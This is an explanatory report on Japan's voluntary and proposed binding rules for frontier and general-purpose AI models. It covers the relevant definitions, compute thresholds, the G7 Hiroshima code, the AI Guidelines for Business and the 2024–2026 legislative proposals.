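# Japan's rules for frontier and general-purpose AI models: definitions and obligations

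## Terms and institutions behind Japan's AI model rules

Japan's rules for frontier and general-purpose AI models consist mostly of guidelines that companies follow voluntarily. The statute behind them, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, is mainly meant to encourage the use of AI and carries no penalties. As of early December 2026, Japan has no binding rules written for the most capable models. On 27 November, a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and would introduce penalties, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government has not yet submitted the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, or decided how capable an AI must be before the duties apply.

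### Models, systems and services

An AI model is a trained mathematical function that uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is the software that engineers build around a model so that people can use it, with an interface, safety filters and perhaps a search tool. A service is a system that a company runs for customers, such as ChatGPT, which is run by the American company OpenAI. OpenAI also makes the models behind ChatGPT available to other companies, which build them into their own products.

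In February 2025, the government's AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI legislation (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会) published an interim report, *中間とりまとめ*, that sorts companies by role. A developer collects data, trains the model and builds the basic system. A provider builds that system into a product and supplies it, either as software for the customer to run or as a finished service. A user, called a business user if it is a company, uses the product or service. The AI Guidelines for Business, the main voluntary code, use the same three roles, and one company can fill all of them.

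Whom a rule binds depends on whether it covers models or services. A rule about models binds the developer, possibly before it has any customers, and even if it publishes its weights and runs no service. A rule about services binds whoever faces the public, which may be a downstream company that has built another company's model into its own product and knows little about how the model was made. The AI Strategy Council and its study group pointed out that a provider may also train a system further after receiving it, so that the developer's risk assessment no longer fits what the customer gets.

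The Cabinet Office expert group that began reviewing AI legislation on 28 October 2026 (the 2026 working group) heard at its first meeting that Japan's existing industry statutes regulate activity close to use and do not cover the development and testing of models. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) reported this in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Even so, the group's outline of 18 November is addressed to the "AI service provider", meaning a company that provides information-processing services using AI. On its face, that wording does not cover a developer that only releases model weights.

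### Foundation, general-purpose and frontier models

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021, and it reached Japanese politics soon after ChatGPT did. The governing Liberal Democratic Party used it in a 2023 draft white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー*, for the type of AI of which large language models are the typical example.

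"General-purpose AI model" is a legal term in the European Union's AI Act for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Japan's AI Strategy Council and its study group distinguished special-purpose AI, built for one job such as speech recognition or driving a car, from general-purpose AI, which learns from more data and handles many jobs. They classed generative AI (AI that produces text, images or program code) as general-purpose, but they presented this as one possible way of classifying AI, not a legal definition.

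In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model stops being one as better models appear. A changing category is hard to write into law, so some statutes use a numerical threshold instead. California and other US states, for example, define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. A model that meets such a definition keeps the legal label long after engineers stop considering it a frontier model.

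The categories of foundation, general-purpose and frontier models overlap because the first describes how a model is made, the second what it can do, and the third how it compares with its rivals. The model behind a leading chatbot belongs to all three. A small language model that runs on a laptop may well be a foundation model and a general-purpose one, but it is not a frontier model. Scientific models are harder to classify. The Japanese research institute RIKEN works with foundation models for science. Such a model might be adaptable to many problems in biology but useless for writing a letter, so it could fall outside a rule for general-purpose models even if it were unusually good at something dangerous.

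Japan's own documents use two more terms. The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries launched in 2023 under Japanese chairmanship, uses the term "advanced AI systems" without a numerical threshold. The 2026 working group refers to AI with performance above a certain level, or high-performance AI for short, but has not set that level.

### Four ways to draw a legal line

Lawmakers can single out the most powerful AI in four main ways: by training compute, measured capability, number of users, or a regulator's designation.

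Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is slightly above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the 10²⁶ of the US state laws. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters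 for each token, only those parameters count. The estimate excludes any later training by trial and error.

Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, with no testing and little room for argument. But compute measures the resources used in training and is only a rough indicator of what the model can do. Japanese experts have had doubts about it from early on. In February 2025, the AI Strategy Council and its study group observed that other countries drew their lines by compute or user numbers, but that high-performing AI no longer depended on scale. They left open which factors Japan should use. At the 2026 working group's first meeting, one participant expected the compute needed to keep falling and wanted models classified by measured capability as well, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported.

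Measured capability is closer than training compute to the harm that worries governments. Testers might check whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, or how much it helps a novice make a weapon. But a test score, unlike training compute, is not a fixed property of a model. It depends on the tools, time and instructions that testers give the model, and the same model may do better a few months later when connected to better software. A developer also learns only after training whether the rules would cover it. Somebody has to choose the tests and the pass mark, then revise both as models improve. The working group's November outline still leans towards defining coverage by capability. It would cover providers of AI whose abilities could play a central part in causing serious harm, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), but it names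 neither a test nor a score.

A company that runs a service can easily count its users, and the count gives some idea of how far a fault could spread. It is a poor guide to the danger of misuse, because misuse requires only one attacker with a strong model. It also leaves out copies of a model that people download and run themselves, which nobody can count. User numbers can, however, be used to establish that a foreign service has a real connection with Japan. The working group's outline would use them this way, applying the law to an overseas service if people in Japan used it to a certain extent.

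Under designation, an authority names the companies or models that must comply. The European Commission can do this for a general-purpose model whose compute is below the EU threshold. Designation lets a regulator cover an efficient model that a formula would miss. A company knows it must comply once it receives notice, but may not know before then. To choose well, the authority also needs some power to obtain information from companies it has not yet designated. Members of the working group worried that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a law applied to them, which counts against both open-ended designation and a vague capability test. In practice, rules combine these tools, for instance by using a compute figure to create a presumption and letting a regulator add or remove models.

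### Who makes and applies the rules

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across ministries, runs the legislative work. Its science, technology and innovation secretariat prepares the papers for the expert groups. The AI Strategic Headquarters, which the AI Promotion Act created, sits above it. The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. It draws up the national AI plan, which the cabinet approves, and can ask other parts of government to cooperate.

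An expert panel advises the Headquarters. *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a Cabinet Office (内閣府) document, listed 16 members under Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. They included academics, lawyers, and executives from Sony and the Tokyo AI developer Sakana AI. Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the 2026 working group under this panel. Four of the group's seven members were on the panel's 2025 list. Neither the panel nor the working group can make law; the cabinet must adopt a bill and the Diet must pass it.

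The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) jointly publish the AI Guidelines for Business. The first edition came out in April 2024 and the current one, version 1.2, in March 2026. On 30 October 2026, MIC began work with METI on an update due in March 2027, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). Different bodies are therefore changing the voluntary guidelines and the proposed statute at the same time. Other authorities apply the laws of their own fields to AI. For example, the Personal Information Protection Commission warned businesses in 2023 about putting personal data into generative AI services.

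The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the technical body. The government set it up in February 2024, after Britain and the United States had created similar institutes, and placed it within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under METI. AISI evaluates models, works on evaluation methods and standards, and publishes guidance on them. It does not license models and cannot punish anyone. The working group wants to enlarge AISI's role but has not worked out how far. If Japan chooses a capability threshold, AISI would be the obvious body to do the testing.

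### From guidelines to penalties

Japanese officials have several ways to get a company to do something, and English summaries tend not to distinguish them. Guidelines, the mildest, describe good practice for everyone in a field. A company that ignores them breaks no law, although a court or a business partner may take them as a sign of what a careful company would have done. Lawyers call such non-binding instruments soft law and binding ones hard law.

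Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*) means that an agency, acting within its field of responsibility, asks a particular person or company to do something or refrain from it, without issuing a binding decision. Compliance is voluntary, and the Act forbids officials to treat a company worse for declining. The AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate and then give this kind of guidance and advice.

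Guidance has often worked in Japan, though it sounds weak on paper, because a company usually has to deal with the same ministry again and does not want a public quarrel. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US policy organisation, describes a "name and shame" mechanism, citing Japanese press reports that the government might publish the names of offending companies. The deterrent would be damage to reputation. It is less clear how well this works on a foreign company with little at stake in Tokyo, and foreign companies supply most of the generative AI that people use in Japan. The working group's November outline recorded that some unnamed companies had refused to cooperate with a government inquiry under the Act.

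Japanese statutes often require people only to "endeavour" to do something, a duty of effort that is close to unenforceable. A plain "must" is stronger, even with no penalty attached. FPF described the AI Promotion Act's duty on businesses to cooperate with the government as one of effort. One Asia Lawyers, a network of law firms, disagreed in *日本の AI 法制* (2026), arguing that the statute uses "endeavour" for businesses' use of AI but "must" for their cooperation with government measures. The Japanese text supports this reading.

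A recommendation (*kankoku*) is a formal call to take specified measures. By itself it is usually administrative guidance, and its force comes from the next step the statute allows, which may be publishing the company's name or issuing an order. An order (*meirei*) is binding. The agency must normally hear the company before issuing one, and the company can challenge it in court. Penalties are the last step, commonly for breaching an order. Japan's personal information law already follows this sequence. The Personal Information Protection Commission can advise a company, then issue a recommendation, then an order, and a company that defies the order commits an offence.

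The AI Strategy Council and its study group favored guidelines over binding rules partly because they argued that guidelines can follow the technology quickly, whereas penalties require precise definitions that take time to write. They also thought that Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that a new regulation could make them drop research or products it did not forbid. They conceded that soft law depends on companies' willingness to act, and concluded that binding rules should be confined to problems that voluntary effort could not be expected to solve. The 2026 working group believes high-performance AI poses such a problem, but it would still penalize companies only for failing to respond to the government's demands, not for developing or using AI itself.

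## 2023 to 2024: voluntary rules for "advanced AI systems"

### The ruling party's white paper

Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted proposals for a new national AI strategy. The team, led by lawmaker Masaaki Taira, heard from researchers, lawyers and companies at seven meetings, and its draft white paper is dated 30 March 2023. A footnote defines a foundation model in the usual way, with GPT and BERT as examples, and adds that developers adapt such a model by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

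The team wrote in the draft that recent research had found a sharp rise in the performance of foundation models once training compute reached 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. It used this range to argue for public spending, because few Japanese companies or institutes could afford computing on that scale. The range was not meant as a legal threshold, and it is between one thousandth and one tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold the EU later set.

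The team was more willing than the government had been to go beyond soft law. Since 2019, officials had relied on guidelines for AI in general and left fields such as medicine and transport to their own statutes. The team expected AI products to cross borders increasingly often and noted that most of the leading foundation models came from American and European platforms. It argued that a Japanese framework entirely unlike those of the United States and Europe would eventually bring more risk than benefit. It asked the government to consider measures, including legislation, against serious human rights violations, threats to national security and interference in democratic processes. It also wanted Japan to use its G7 presidency that year to help write international rules.

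### How the G7 described advanced AI

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima Process after their May 2023 summit there. By the end of October they had agreed on guiding principles and a longer code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI systems. Their digital ministers then added principles for everyone who builds, supplies or uses such systems, and combined the documents into a Comprehensive Policy Framework. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa) dates the ministers' endorsement to 1 December 2023 and calls the framework the first policy package of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed on.

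The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", which include "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". The code then refers to all of these as "advanced AI systems". It contains no figure for training compute, test scores or users.

The G7 did not specify which systems a model should be compared with to decide whether it is among the most advanced. A Japanese company might have the best model for the Japanese language and still be a year behind American and Chinese developers, so the answer could depend on whether the comparison is national or global. The G7 also did not explain whether a system leaves the category when newer ones overtake it. The wording is also ambiguous, since "most advanced" could apply to foundation models alone, in which case every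 generative AI system would count. The definition's opening words make that reading unlikely, but *Documents of Achievement*, on the Hiroshima AI Process's website, comes close to it by referring to "advanced AI systems, including foundational models and generative AI", without "most".

### What the code asks of developers

The code lists eleven actions. The G7 meant them for universities and public bodies as well as companies, and asked each organization to apply them in proportion to the risks. It presented the code as guidance "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". In a leaders' statement, the G7 (2023) also promised to review and update the documents as the technology changed.

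Testing before release is the most detailed action. Developers should combine internal tests with independent outside ones, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should test in secure environments at several points in development, and keep records of their data and decisions so that others can trace a fault. The G7 listed the dangers to look for:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
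- the ability to find and exploit flaws in software
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- disinformation and other threats to democratic values
- a chain reaction that could harm a whole city or field of activity.

The 2023 list already included cyberattacks, the main concern of the bill that the government's panel outlined in November 2026. The G7 added that the same cyber abilities can be useful for defence and may be appropriate to include in a system. The code sets no score at which a developer should delay or cancel a release.

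After release, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse. The G7 encouraged them to reward outsiders who find weaknesses, for instance through bounties. Developers should also share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with one another and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. This is the code's version of incident reporting, but the code does not define an incident, set a deadline or name an authority to receive reports.

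The security action covers model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Developers should keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access, and guard against theft by their own staff. The stated aim is to prevent "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access, so the code does not stop developers from publishing their own weights.

For transparency, developers should publish a report with every significant new release. It should describe the system's abilities and limits, its suitable and unsuitable uses, the evaluations of its risks, and the red-teaming results. Developers should also disclose their risk-management policies. A separate action covers provenance, meaning evidence of where content came from. Where the technology allows, developers should use watermarks or similar marks that identify the service or model behind a text or image. These marks need not identify the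 user. Developers should also try to offer tools that let people check whether the developer's system made a given item.

The remaining actions concern safety research, the use of AI on problems such as climate change and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property in training data.

### The OECD reporting framework

The G7 had promised in the code to propose ways of monitoring whether organizations carried out the actions. Its members agreed in December 2024 on a reporting framework, which began operating in February 2025 with the help of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. Participating companies answer written questions about how they follow the code, on themes including risk evaluation, security, incident management and provenance. The OECD publishes the answers on its website.

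The first reports appeared on 22 April 2025. One Asia Lawyers counted 19 organizations then, seven of them Japanese companies, and 24 by December. *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026), the current AI Guidelines for Business from MIC and METI, gives a total of 25 by March 2026, including nine Japanese companies. The ministries also pass on benefits that participants have described, such as better coordination between teams and a way to compare their practices with an international standard.

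A report makes a company's stated practices public, so customers, journalists and rivals can compare them with its conduct. But the company checks its own compliance and writes its own answers. If it reports that it tests whether its models could help with biological weapons, readers learn only that it claims to do so, not whether the test was hard enough or whether a bad result would have stopped a release. Taking part also doesn't show that a company makes advanced AI. The ministries note that companies that only provide AI systems can answer most of the questions too.

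### The AI Guidelines for Business

Japan brought the Hiroshima documents into its domestic guidance in April 2024. According to *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (MIC and METI, 2024), the new AI Guidelines for Business merged three earlier sets, on developing AI (2017), using it (2019) and governing it within companies (2022). The ministries published a draft in December 2023, took public comments in January and February, and released version 1.0 on 19 April 2024. Version 1.1 followed on 28 March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026.

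MIC and METI justify voluntary guidelines much as the AI Strategy Council and its study group did, and add that Japan is counting on AI to ease its labour shortage. They warn that a company may lose business if the public judges its precautions inadequate. The guidelines cover every kind of AI and every organization, including government bodies, that develops, provides or uses AI in its work. They do not cover consumers or those who only supply data.

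A company in any role should respect human rights and attend to safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries also expect it to contribute to AI education, fair competition and innovation. The table gives the main duties they set out for each role, based on MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026) and the full guidelines.

| Subject | Developer | Provider | Business user |
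|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prepare the system for unexpected conditions and state its intended uses | Stay within those uses and check that customers' conditions match them | Stay within the provider's intended uses and weigh the accuracy and risk of outputs |
| Fairness | Check training data and models for bias | Monitor the model for bias and ask the developer to reassess it if necessary | Watch for bias in input data and prompts |
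| Privacy | Handle personal data in training sets lawfully | Limit access to personal data and respond to violations | Avoid entering personal data improperly |
| Security | Build in protection and follow new methods of attack | Protect the service and deal with vulnerabilities | Follow the provider's precautions and protect confidential information |
| Transparency | Tell providers and others about risks, faults and updates | Tell users that the service contains AI, and explain its risks and faults | Inform people affected by decisions that draw on AI output |
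| Accountability | Document data, labelling and algorithms | Write terms of service and a privacy policy | Follow the terms and answer enquiries |

The duties depend on each company passing information to the next. A provider can hardly stay within the developer's intended uses if the developer has not stated them. The ministries ask companies to share this information, but the guidelines give a provider no right to demand it.

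MIC and METI copied the Hiroshima definition of advanced AI systems, including the words "most advanced", and added the G7's principles and code to the ordinary duties. Under their *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025), the additional principles were for businesses involved with advanced AI systems, and developers of those systems were also to comply with the code.

### What version 1.2 changed

Version 1.2 applies the Hiroshima principles for all AI actors more widely. Every business involved with AI "should" now act in line with them, whether or not its system is advanced. For developers of advanced systems, the ministries changed the wording on the code from "should comply" to "it is desirable to refer to" it. The title of one appendix, which in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）概要* (2025) referred to matters to comply with when developing advanced AI, is now just the code's name. Neither version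 was binding, so companies' legal duties didn't change, but a customer that wants a developer to follow the code now has weaker official wording to cite.

Despite the wider audience, a business must still work out which parts of the principles are relevant to it. The principles still concern the design, supply and use of advanced AI systems, and according to their text, some elements can apply only to organizations that develop those systems.

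Most of the other changes responded to new products. The ministries defined an AI agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. They also defined physical AI, which acts on the material world through machines such as robots. They added risks of autonomy, including unintended actions and leaks of internal data through connected software. Their remedies include giving an agent only the permissions it needs and keeping a person involved in important decisions. In *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), MIC and METI also tell developers that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are plausible explanations and do not reveal how it reached the decision.

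The same briefing records doubts about whether the three roles still fit the way companies work. The ministries kept the roles but clarified that adjusting a model through further training is the developer's role and connecting it to a company's documents is the provider's. They also defined training as setting or improving a model's parameters, so giving a model instructions or examples in a prompt does not count as training.

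### The review of the risk list

In August 2026, the ministries set up a working group to revise the list of AI risks in the guidelines' appendix. It is separate from the Cabinet Office's 2026 working group. Hiroshi Nakagawa, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the nine-member group, which includes people from SoftBank, Rakuten and the insurer Tokio Marine. The ten-page section under review has more than 20 headings, including attacks on training data, false output, overdependence, disinformation and energy use. MIC concedes in its papers that version 1.2 merely added the risks of agents and robots to a list written for earlier AI.

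The group met on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October. It moved from a draft list of risks to a method for classifying them and a draft statement of basic principles. Outsiders cannot judge the substance of the discussions, because the secretariat did not publish its explanatory papers for any of the three meetings and the minutes do not record what members said. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, in *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), pointed out that the group's charter makes publication the default. The ministries plan to put the update, due in March 2027, to a MIC advisory council before publishing it.

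### A company that fine-tunes and sells a chatbot

Suppose a Tokyo company licenses a large language model from an American developer, fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations, and sells the resulting chatbot to retailers. Under the ministries' briefing, the company is both a developer and a provider because it fine-tunes the model and provides the system. If it also uses the chatbot to answer its own customers, it is a business user too. The retailers are business users, and the guidelines do not cover their shoppers.

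As a developer, the company should choose an original model whose licence allows commercial use, find out what it can about the training data, and make sure that nobody has tampered with the model. The conversation records probably contain names and complaints, so the company has to handle them as the personal information law requires. It should also look for bias in the records and in the finished model, build in security, and document what it did.

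As a provider, it should keep the chatbot within the uses the American developer intended, and consider whether a retailer's circumstances differ from those the developer had in mind. It should add safeguards against harmful answers and tell retailers about the chatbot's limits and known faults. It also needs terms of service, a privacy policy and a way to deal with vulnerabilities after the sale.

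If the company left the model's parameters unchanged and gave the model only written instructions and a searchable set of product manuals, it would be a provider rather than a developer, even though retailers might notice no difference between the two chatbots.

The guidelines do not make clear whether the company develops an advanced AI system. If the American model is among the best in the world, the fine-tuned version may be too, and the company is arguably its developer. The ministries would then consider it desirable for the company to refer to a code that covers weapons risks and the protection of model weights. A company that fine-tunes through the American developer's online service may never hold the weights, but it could still usefully test whether fine-tuning had weakened the original safeguards. A footnote in the guidelines says that even providers and users who fine-tune a model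 should look after safety as a developer would. Neither the code nor the guidelines explain how to divide the rest of the work between the two companies.

### Does the vague definition matter?

The chatbot company can't be sure whether the code covers it because the code defines its category by example. Defenders of this approach usually argue that voluntary rules can tolerate such uncertainty because mistakes have minor consequences. A company that wrongly thinks the code covers it will do some extra testing, in proportion to the risk, and a company that wrongly thinks it is exempt breaks no law. A numerical threshold set in October 2023 might also have become outdated, whereas "most advanced" still refers to whichever systems lead the field.

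This defence works for a company that wants to be careful, since it can follow the code without first deciding whether it has to. But a reluctant company can conclude that its system is not among the most advanced and skip the tests for weapons and cyber risks. Nobody would correct it, because neither the G7 nor the ministries gave anyone the job of deciding which systems count, and the public would bear the harm if the system turned out to be dangerous. The vagueness also makes participation hard to judge, because without an agreed list of advanced AI developers, nobody can tell whether the 25 reporting organizations include most of them.

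The defence weakens further when other rules build on the voluntary ones. The government's December 2025 guidelines under Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act refer companies to the Hiroshima documents, and Diet committees have asked for Hiroshima reports to count towards reporting duties in Japanese law, according to One Asia Lawyers. A company needs to know beforehand whether a legal duty applies to it, and it cannot tell from the phrase "most advanced".

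## 2024 to early 2025: the first proposals for binding duties on model developers

### The ruling party's outline

The Hiroshima code left developers to judge whether their systems were advanced. In February 2024, two months before the AI Guidelines for Business appeared, five legal experts from a working group under the Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team proposed giving that decision to the state. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024) sketches a "basic law for promoting responsible AI" in 19 slides. It was a discussion draft, not a bill or party policy. In *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, Reuters relayed a newspaper report that the project team also planned to draft rules with penalties for foundation model developers such as OpenAI.

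The experts based their case on two scenarios. In the first, a large American developer voluntarily gives the Japanese government some information in normal times. When something goes wrong, the developer responds first to the American and European authorities that have legal powers over it. Japan gets less information and gets it later, and the damage may spread in the meantime. In the second, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima Process launches a service in Japan using its own frontier model. The government cannot assess the risk because it knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security.

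Under the outline, the state would designate companies that develop foundation models "of a certain scale and purpose". The experts gave no figures, but suggested possible criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data and whether a model was general-purpose. Their examples did not include training compute.

The experts also left much of the procedure open. The state might require companies to notify it, or it might designate them on its own initiative, in which case it might first need powers to investigate them. The experts had not decided whether to punish companies that failed to notify the state, or whether to cover only models used in services offered in Japan. They also listed as an open question whether regulating the developers of foundation models was necessary and justifiable.

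*Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law* (2024), written for English-speaking readers by a law firm's research arm, the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, says the draft was not meant to include small models or start-ups. That is a fair guess at what "a certain scale" means, but the outline does not exempt start-ups, and a young company with a large enough model could have been covered.

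### Seven duties, reports and penalties

A designated developer would have to set up internal arrangements for seven things:

- testing the safety of AI in especially high-risk areas, both internally and through outsiders, for example by red-teaming
- sharing information about risks with other companies and the government
- investing in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights
- having third parties find and report vulnerabilities
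- telling users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publishing what its AI can and cannot do
- promoting research on the risks AI poses to society.

Tonomura and colleagues took the list from voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the US government. They left out the eighth item, on building AI to help solve society's greatest challenges, and changed the item on AI-made content. The companies had promised ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, including watermarks, whereas the Japanese duty was to notify users that generative AI was in use. A notice on a chatbot's website would not help someone who later saw a fake video on social media.

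The law would state the duties only in general terms. Companies or industry associations would write and publish standards or codes of conduct setting out the details. This arrangement, known as co-regulation, already existed in Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms, which the experts cited as a model. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute gave the scale and frequency of red-teaming as examples of what industry would decide. The experts had yet to decide whether outside stakeholders should help write the codes and whether private bodies should certify developers.

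Designated developers would report regularly on their compliance, either to the state or to a third party such as AISI. The state would review the reports, with input from stakeholders if it wished, and publish its assessment. In some cases it would also demand corrections. If a developer neglected its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further reports and inspect its premises.

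The outline is inconsistent about what would be punishable. One slide provides for surcharges (financial penalties imposed by an administrative agency) and criminal penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order, while the summary slide refers to breaches of "duties" or orders. A developer that skipped red-teaming but reported this honestly could be penalised for skipping the tests under the summary slide's broader wording, but under the other slide's wording it would face a penalty only if it then defied an order. The experts left the amounts, the conduct that would be criminal and the starting date to be decided later.

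The Liberal Democratic Party endorsed the general idea in April. Its *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the successor to its 2023 white paper, reprinted the summary slide in an appendix. The party asked the government to draw on the experts' thinking and create a minimal legal framework for AI models that pose extremely large risks. It still wanted the voluntary guidelines to be the foundation of Japanese policy, and it left the government to decide which models to cover and what their developers should do.

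### The government's matrix of May 2024

The government responded on 22 May, when the AI Strategy Council discussed *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper by the AI Strategy Team (AI戦略チーム), which coordinates AI policy across ministries. The team acknowledged that Japan had no hard law of the kind that Europe and the United States applied to large or high-risk AI, and sorted the possible responses by a company's role and the level of risk.

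| | High impact and high risk | Low impact and low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Consider whether a law is needed to supplement the guidelines | Rely on guidelines and avoid regulation, because many are start-ups or researchers |
| Providers and users | Use the statutes of each industry; where there are none, work out specific requirements and use the guidelines meanwhile | Rely on guidelines; encourage companies to publish their AI policies, with certification as a possible addition |

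A separate box covered the government's own purchases and use of AI, and its collection of information about risks. The team called the matrix one possible way of arranging the issues and said the test for high and low risk needed more work. It placed at least large general-purpose models in the high-risk column, describing them as powerful, widely used and very harmful if misused. This description makes some models hard to place, such as a specialised biology model that might have only a few hundred users and still be dangerous.

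The team said guidelines might not be enough for developers in the high-risk column, for reasons including security risks, the need to respond to incidents and the difficulty of controlling risks once many companies and people were using a model. The purpose of a law would be to protect life, liberty, property and fundamental rights. The team also suggested considering dual-use AI (AI with both civilian and military uses), crime and economic security.

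The team doubted that a model's size would remain a good guide to its performance, so it proposed also considering the model's use and other factors. It wanted any law to apply to foreign companies, and raised the possibility of acting against the supply or use of their AI in Japan if they did not comply. The duties, based on the Hiroshima documents, would be to assess risks, reduce them and give information to the businesses concerned. As in the party outline, the law would set the basic rules, and AISI or a similar body would work out the details with industry. The team proposed neither designation nor penalties for these developers.

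Providers and users already faced rules in many risky fields. A manufacturer of high-risk medical devices needs the health minister's approval whether or not the device contains AI, and the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. Self-driving cars need authorisation under vehicle law. In recruitment, the team found AI that screened video interviews, but a person made a final check of the applicants the AI rejected. The team saw no immediate need for new rules where AI supported human judgment, but thought the government would have to consider further safeguards once AI replaced that judgment.

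The team treated AI likely to be misused as a separate category, because easier AI development had increased the threat of fraud and disinformation. The category did not depend on size, so it could include a small model built for scams. The team said public bodies should investigate when such AI caused harm or seemed likely to, publish their findings and warn people. It noted that some people wanted the government to be able to order improvements and name offenders. It suggested studying a system at AISI like Japan's existing one for software vulnerabilities, in which a public agency investigates and publishes the steps companies or users should take.

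That day the council decided to start examining regulation as early as the summer. Jiji Press reported in *AI法規制、検討開始へ* (2024) that the main targets would be developers of the most harmful or dangerous generative AI, and that the government wanted to prevent AI that could lead to weapons, terrorism or human rights violations.

### The Study Group

The AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) set up the AI Institutional Study Group on 19 July 2024. Its 14 members included lawyers, academics, the head of AISI, a consumer adviser and people from Fujitsu, NTT and NEC. Tonomura and Ikegai were members and Okada sat on the council, so three of the five people who wrote the party outline took part in the review. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida opened the first meeting on 2 August with four principles, which Jiji Press listed in *AI法規制で初会合* (2024): balance safety with innovation, keep the rules flexible, follow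 international guidelines, and have the government buy and use AI properly.

In August and September the group heard from 15 companies, researchers and other bodies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and the city of Kobe. It next met on 26 December and spent an hour on a draft of the interim report. Later that morning, the group and the council approved the draft in a half-hour joint session. The final version followed on 4 February 2025.

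Besides its general case for soft law, the group argued that existing laws already covered most of the risks. The interim report by the AI Strategy Council and its study group matched 14 kinds of risk with the laws that applied. For example, criminal law covers defamation by deepfake and the creation of computer viruses with AI, while product liability law covers AI products that malfunction. The only risk with no law listed was humans losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at a wide range of tasks).

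Many of these laws apply to whoever misuses AI, or apply only after someone has been harmed. The offence of creating a virus, for instance, does not require a model's developer to test beforehand whether the model can write one. The comparison with existing law therefore supports the group's view that Japan did not need a new offence for every misuse of AI, but it has little bearing on the party experts' case for duties on developers before anything goes wrong.

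The group wanted each industry's ministry to use its existing statutes first, and to consider new rules only if those proved insufficient. It wanted any new rule to protect interests that truly needed protection, make clear what it prohibited, and be manageable for small companies. The group also thought a legal duty would influence companies, even foreign ones, without a penalty.

### Large models and the power of inquiry

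The interim report has no separate category for developers of large models. The group wrote more generally that the government should consider whether rules were needed where AI caused or was likely to cause serious harm to people, society or national security. The government would first have to identify which kind of model created the risk, which of its properties was responsible, and who would be harmed. The group left the use of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the ministries concerned. Its proposed scheme therefore largely excluded the dangers that had led the US government and the party experts to look at frontier models.

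Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired both bodies, still addressed these models at their joint session. According to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), he said the state should respond to the risks of AI "including large-scale general-purpose AI" by writing guidelines based on the Hiroshima documents, encouraging companies to follow them, investigating malicious cases and keeping track of what the main AI companies were doing.

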